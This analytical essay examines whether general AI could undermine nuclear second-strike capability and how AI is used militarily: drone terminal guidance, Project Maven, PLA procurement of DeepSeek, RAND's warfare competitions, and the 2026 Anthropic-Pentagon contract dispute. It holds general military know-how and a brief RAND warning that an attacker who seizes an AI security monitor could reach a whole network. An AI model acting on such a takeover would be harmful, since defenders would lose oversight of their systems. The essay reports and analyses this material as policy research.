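General AI could make missile defence more affordable by lowering the cost of interceptors. Pimpale thinks costs could fall enough for a superpower to afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. At the CBO's average of $22 million each, replacing a fifth of the space-based interceptors every year would cost $440 billion a year. If robot factories cut the price by nine tenths, that would fall to $44 billion, which the United States could afford. Like Aschenbrenner, Pimpale is betting on automated industry, and the benefits would take years to arrive. Rivals would see the satellites going up and could start building more missiles or decoys, which would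 also be cheaper to make if the rivals had similar factories.

### Methods nobody has thought of

All these limits apply to methods that armed forces already use or can imagine. Aschenbrenner's side can reply that superintelligence matters because it might find a method nobody has thought of. A general asked in 1935 how to destroy a city would not have mentioned splitting uranium atoms, but ten years later a single uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima. A superintelligence might discover a new way to sense submarines, or a cheap weapon that disables missiles in their silos. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could invent something very hard to foresee.

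Listing the difficulties of known methods cannot refute this possibility. Geist argues more generally that some of the problems may be computationally intractable, meaning that even an extremely advanced AI could never finish the calculation. Winter-Levy is not willing to go that far. Like known methods, however, a new one would have to work against submarines, trucks and silos at the same moment, and the attacker could not test it on them first.

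A president would have to trust an AI's assurance that it had located every Chinese weapon before acting on it. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such an assurance without question, let alone launch hundreds of warheads because of it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union.

That restraint is partly a political choice, and some strategists would accept less than certainty. The academic theory of mutual assured destruction holds that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is pointless, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes the second view might find AI useful even if it fell well short of making a perfect strike possible.

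The other uncertainty is how quickly a new capability would arrive. Defenders can usually adapt, but only if they have time. Deploying sensors across an ocean or launching 100,000 satellites would give a rival years of warning. But if AI suddenly let a country get much more out of the intelligence it already collects, its rivals might not notice, and for a few months it might know where their submarines were.

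### How a shield can make both sides less safe

A missile defence that could not stop a full attack may still stop the warheads that survive a first strike. Suppose a rival has 400 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 20. Pimpale says the United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing two at each of the 20 warheads would let about four through. With 100 interceptors that each had a 70% chance of success, firing five at each warhead would leave about a 5% chance that any got through.

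A country may build a missile shield only for protection against North Korea. Its rival still has to consider what the shield could do combined with a first strike, because a defence looks the same whether or not its owner plans to attack. The rival can respond by building more weapons. If it quadruples its arsenal, 80 warheads survive a first strike, and the defender needs 400 interceptors to fire five at each. Both countries have then spent a great deal, and the balance between them is roughly unchanged, but the world has 1,200 more warheads. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the same cycle in the search for launchers, with countries building up their nuclear forces to offset their rivals' better surveillance.

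A government that fears losing its weapons may also respond in more dangerous ways. It may let junior commanders launch them, or decide to fire as soon as its radars show an attack, before it can rule out a false alarm. Geist told the World Economic Forum (2018) that new AI capabilities might make people think "they're going to lose if they hesitate". In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to shoot first because it feared the other was about to.

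All of this could happen even if the capability does not exist. Geist and Andrew Lohn found in a 2018 RAND paper that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could substantially undermine a country's sense of security, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk countries will take with AI in their nuclear forces. Russia, for example, is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that could bypass missile defences, although no existing defence could stop its ordinary missiles. China can't inspect an American laboratory to confirm that no breakthrough is near, and American officials and executives say that one is. Lalwani therefore wants governments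 to be careful when they speak publicly about the need to race.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe a dilemma for anyone who wants to race for dominance: if general AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner can't dictate to its nuclear rivals, and if it breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger.

### Protecting a deterrent without being first

Disarming a rival is easy to confuse with preserving one's own second-strike capability, which is the real defensive benefit. Disarming a rival might well require superintelligence and would require getting it first. It is an offensive goal, even if its supporters hope it would end the rivalry peacefully.

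A country can keep its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, without general AI. Quieter submarines, more of them at sea, deep bunkers and backup radios help, whatever AI its adversary has. Narrow software can guide interceptors, and general-purpose models can search for flaws in command networks. General AI might help design quieter submarines or cheaper interceptors, and it would be most valuable for anticipating a method of attack that no human strategist had considered.

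Whether that help has to arrive before the rival's AI depends on how long an attack takes to prepare. The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only buy a country time to strengthen its deterrent. It argues that a country without comparable AI will not do this fast enough, and that even nuclear states will eventually lose their power. If this is right, falling years behind would be very dangerous for a democracy, but it is much less clear that a few months would matter. A country seven months behind, roughly China's average distance from the United States since 2023, would have similar models long before its rival could deploy sensors throughout an ocean or build large numbers of interceptors. The case for being first is stronger for attacks that need no construction, such as breaking into a command network or suddenly making sense of years of stored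 sonar recordings. Governments can prepare for both now by keeping some launch channels off digital networks and changing where their submarines patrol before anyone has learned the pattern.

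## Drones, intelligence analysis and military command

Amodei usually uses the example of a force of AI-driven drones to explain how a Chinese lead in AI could become military power. Armed forces already use AI in drones, in sorting intelligence and in staff work. Most of this AI is either narrow software or a general-purpose model that a company also sells to the public.

### Guidance in the last seconds of a drone's flight

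The most common attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that cost a few hundred dollars and carry an explosive. The pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Many drones miss because they lose the radio link, either to a jammer near the target or when they drop behind a building. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. A computer on the drone then compares each video frame with the one before, works out where the target has moved and keeps steering towards it after the signal is lost.

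Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If a $500 drone hits 15% of the time, each hit takes about $3,300 worth of drones. Guidance that added $200 to the price and raised the hit rate to 75% would cut that to about $930. Bondar's figures are rough because they come from a battlefield rather than a controlled trial, and results vary with weather, jamming and the target.

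Even so, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues write in a RAND paper, *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that operators still fly most drones in the war by hand and that the drones do not coordinate with one another. As an alternative to terminal guidance, both armies also fly drones without AI that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the video and can't be jammed.

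### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), the military was soon using Maven's algorithms to identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria. The first versions were narrow image-recognition systems. People labelled vehicles and buildings in thousands of pictures, and the software learned to mark similar objects in new ones. A later version, built by the defence software company Palantir, shows these detections on a map alongside other intelligence and helps staff pass targets to the units that will attack them.

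Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and reported in 2024 that about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between exercises and a real war, and the corps had practised with the software for years. Maven was also worse than soldiers at identifying targets. It correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers in the corps, Bloomberg reported in 2024. Most of the gain therefore probably came from connecting databases, sensors and units that had not shared information before.

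### General-purpose models in staff work

A military staff reads reports, drafts orders and compares plans, work similar to what a general-purpose model does for an office. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Amodei said in February 2026 that the Pentagon and other security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. At the end of that month OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

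The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force. It directed officials to have the newest commercial models ready for military use within 30 days of public release. The strategy assumes that private companies will keep improving their models and the government's job is to adopt them faster.

The contracts show demand for these models but offer little evidence on whether commanders make better decisions with them. A campaign plan is harder to check than a translation, which an analyst can compare with the original, because a plan may look convincing until somebody tries to carry it out. A paper reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that AI could correct many weaknesses in American combat power if the Pentagon can confidently predict what the algorithms will do in sensitive uses. The paper concluded that the Pentagon could not make such predictions at the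 time.

### What Chinese documents show

In 2020 Xi Jinping described the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in three steps. Mechanisation gives it modern weapons. "Informatisation" connects those weapons and collects data from them. "Intelligentization" uses AI to manage that information, speed up decisions and make the weapons more autonomous. Xi wants a world-class force by the middle of the century.

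Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles, published between January 2024 and July 2025, from 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. Most were about speeding up the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The researchers found reports of units in several regions using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts of its use in teaching and simulated training. But they found only conceptual discussion of faster battlefield decisions and drones that work together.

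PLA writers also complain that the PLA has too little combat data to train AI on and too few officers who understand AI. Wang and colleagues point out that the PLA may confine sensitive work to classified journals, so the absence of published results is weak evidence that no such work exists.

Purchasing records show more specific plans. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software that could combine data from many sensors, help choose targets and use public data to inform strategic decisions. More recently, the PLA has asked for language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, according to CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, conclude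 from procurement documents that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek, and describe plans to use it throughout command and intelligence. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind their study.

The latest records come from a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In October 2024 the PLA wanted models from the Chinese company Zhipu for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In a July 2026 notice, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computers set up for training, and asked for help with "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

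Anthropic goes further than this evidence when it says DeepSeek models are "deployed" to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The public record supports the weaker claim that the PLA is buying general-purpose models, wants them for combat and uses AI in routine support work.

The PLA also makes narrow systems using American general-purpose models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes the resulting models as small, specialised and able to run locally without large data centres. This makes them suitable for a vehicle or a field headquarters. A better American model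 can therefore also help China build better weapons, unless its maker prevents this kind of copying.

### Four competitions in warfare

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND divide warfare into four contests and ask how AI might affect each. They conclude that the US military should use AI to support mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

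**Quantity against quality.** The United States has long preferred small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons. ScienceBlog describes RAND's counterexample, in which 300 superb fighter jets meet 950 cheaper drones. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War:

fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 300 jets fight 950 drones and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. RAND based the ninefold advantage on that of the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, over the American P-51 Mustang, and thinks no side is likely to do much better against a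 capable opponent.

Cost matters as much as numbers. RAND estimates that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. If the 300 jets cost as much as J-20s, the drone force needed to match them looks like this:

| How many times more lethal each jet is | Drones needed to match 300 jets | Cost of the drones, in jets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 128 |
| 9 | 900 | 191 |
| 16 | 1,200 | 255 |
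| 25 | 1,500 | 319 |

The jets are better value only if each is more than about 22 times as lethal as a drone. The formula assumes that every aircraft can reach and shoot at the enemy. This is unlikely over an area as large as the western Pacific, where cheap drones may lack the range.

Mass production therefore largely decides this contest. Better AI can still help, because a software improvement reaches every drone in the force, but a country with half as many drones as its rival would need each one to be four times as effective to match it. General AI would have a larger effect if it also made factories much more productive.

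AI can help armed forces hide assets such as submarines and missile launchers, and it can help their opponents find them. RAND notes that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, a class of problems for which no known method solves every large case quickly. But armed forces often need only a good guess, so this limit does not guarantee that hiding will work.

A more general system might be better at both deception and detection, since deceiving an enemy requires some idea of what the enemy expects to see. Deception still needs physical decoys, and detection needs sensors in the right places. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) lists 3D printing, new materials and uncrewed vehicles alongside AI among the technologies changing deception. Integration and production probably matter more than the quality of the planning model if the two sides' models are close, and less if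 one side's model is far ahead.

**Centralised or dispersed command.** RAND expects mission command to survive the arrival of brilliant AI generals and autonomous weapons. Under this system, which many Western armies already practise, senior officers set the goal and local units decide how to reach it. Headquarters and front-line units would each still know things the other doesn't, however intelligent both are, so RAND expects neither a war run entirely from headquarters nor one fought without a headquarters. The outcome depends mainly on reliable communications, shared data and trained staff.

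General capability could still help a weak officer corps. The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for skills its officers often lack, such as judging a situation and making operational decisions independently. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA uses more advanced AI to make up for these gaps. If that worked, the PLA might gain more from a good model than would a military whose officers already have those skills.

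General capability matters most in cyber offence and defence, for the reasons given in the section on cyber defence. RAND hopes AI will help defenders by producing code with fewer flaws, but warns that an attacker who took over an AI security monitor could reach the whole network the monitor protects.

According to ScienceBlog, RAND expects that armed forces which only add AI to their existing methods will lose to those that reorganise, and thinks the advantage may go to whoever manages that transition best. This prediction is hard to test before a war, and the square law is a very simple model. But the prediction fits the experience of the 18th Airborne Corps, which became much more productive with recognition software that was worse than a soldier at spotting tanks.

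Ben Zweibelson takes nearly the opposite view in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press. He uses "general AI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, calls the technology the ultimate asymmetric weapon, and expects that no one without it could stop it. In his scenario, American general AI achieves nearly a century of scientific progress, including a defence that stops any incoming weapon, before the American and Chinese systems destroy each other and most modern technology within hours. If AI could do that, counting drones would be pointless. But Zweibelson assumes the step that RAND examines, from a very intelligent machine to working weapons in the hands of an armed force, and the destruction in his scenario leaves the first country to build general AI with no lasting gain.

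### From a new model to the field

Anthropic's claim that a government can put a new AI capability "onto the field in weeks, not years" is plausible for some software. If thousands of drones already carry suitable cameras and computers, engineers can send them a better tracking program almost as soon as they have tested it. The Pentagon has a similar target of 30 days for installing new commercial models.

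Installing a model takes a military less time than the rest of adopting it. Maven had been running for about seven years when Probasco reported the 18th Airborne Corps's results. The PLA asked for commercial language models in October 2024 and was still ordering one for a training range 21 months later. Removing a model also takes time. When the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to stop using Claude, it ordered its staff to do so as soon as practical but allowed up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

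In *The "AI RMA"*, Owen Daniels considers whether AI will bring about a revolution in military affairs. He says such a revolution needs new technology, new military systems built around it, new ways of operating and changes in organisation. A new AI model supplies the first of these. Daniels thinks that in the near term AI is more likely to complete an older revolution, the linking of long-range sensors to precise weapons, than to start a new one.

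Anthropic's claim thus holds for forces that have already bought and connected the hardware and trained people to use it, but fails for most others. A country that leads in models can therefore field a capability later than its rival. Suppose the United States gets a model that can coordinate swarms seven months before China, but needs 12 months to fit it to its drones, test it and train units. If China has prepared and needs only three months, Chinese units will have the capability after ten months and American units after 12. Extending the American lead in models by two months would only bring the two countries level, while cutting American adoption time to three months would put American units seven months ahead.

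### Which military uses depend on general AI

Drones can follow a marked vehicle, and software can pick out tanks in a photograph, without general AI. Staff work requires a system that can handle many subjects, but general-purpose models already do it, with people checking the results. General AI would add the most if it could run a large operation without that checking and adapt to events nobody had planned for. Commanders might have reason not to want this, because they would be relying on the system where they could least verify its judgement.

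Engineers built terminal guidance and Maven's first recognition software without general AI. They may need it for later systems, such as a swarm that invents its own tactics, though such a swarm could run on a small model trained by a larger one. A country might also use general AI to design cheaper drones and the factories that make them. By RAND's reasoning, this could matter more than improving the pilot.

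As with missile defence, a democracy would need its interceptors, guns and jammers in place before Chinese drones arrived, whichever country had the better model. A rival whose swarms suddenly coordinated far better could still win a short war before the defender adapted. That risk is the best military reason for keeping up with the leading models and adopting them quickly, but it does not show that the side with a lead of a few months would win.

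### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, a leading American AI company, from its systems because the two could not agree on what Claude, the company's model, could be used for. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited its model's use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept that language. The company refused on the 26th.

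On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". Such findings are meant to protect government systems from unsafe suppliers. The restrictions also covered contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work.

Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He was also concerned that AI can combine scattered records of people's movements and web browsing into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The government can legally buy some of these records without a warrant. A rule that allows every lawful use offers little protection where the law has not caught up with the technology.

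The Pentagon said it had no wish to do either of these things, but would not let a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out. It also argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if the company believed its limits were being crossed. A commander would have good reason to worry about a weapon whose maker could switch it off, but the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic cooperate, which is hard to reconcile with calling its product too risky to use.

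The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon relied on two legal grounds and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude.

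On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

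Anthropic's limits probably do little to weaken the United States in its rivalry with China. The Pentagon can buy terminal guidance for drones from other companies, and no public evidence shows the PLA using general-purpose models to run autonomous weapons. Excluding Anthropic may do more harm, because it deprives the armed forces of one of the best available models and shows other companies that disagreement can be expensive.

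Both sides wanted the United States to lead in military AI but still disagreed about who should control it. The entente strategy assumes that power is safer with democracies because they answer to voters, courts and legislatures. Here, a company tried to set limits by contract, the executive branch tried to remove them, and judges had to apply a 2018 procurement law with no provisions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Neither Amodei nor Hegseth holds elected office. Congress could write the limits into law, and they would then bind every supplier and every defence secretary.
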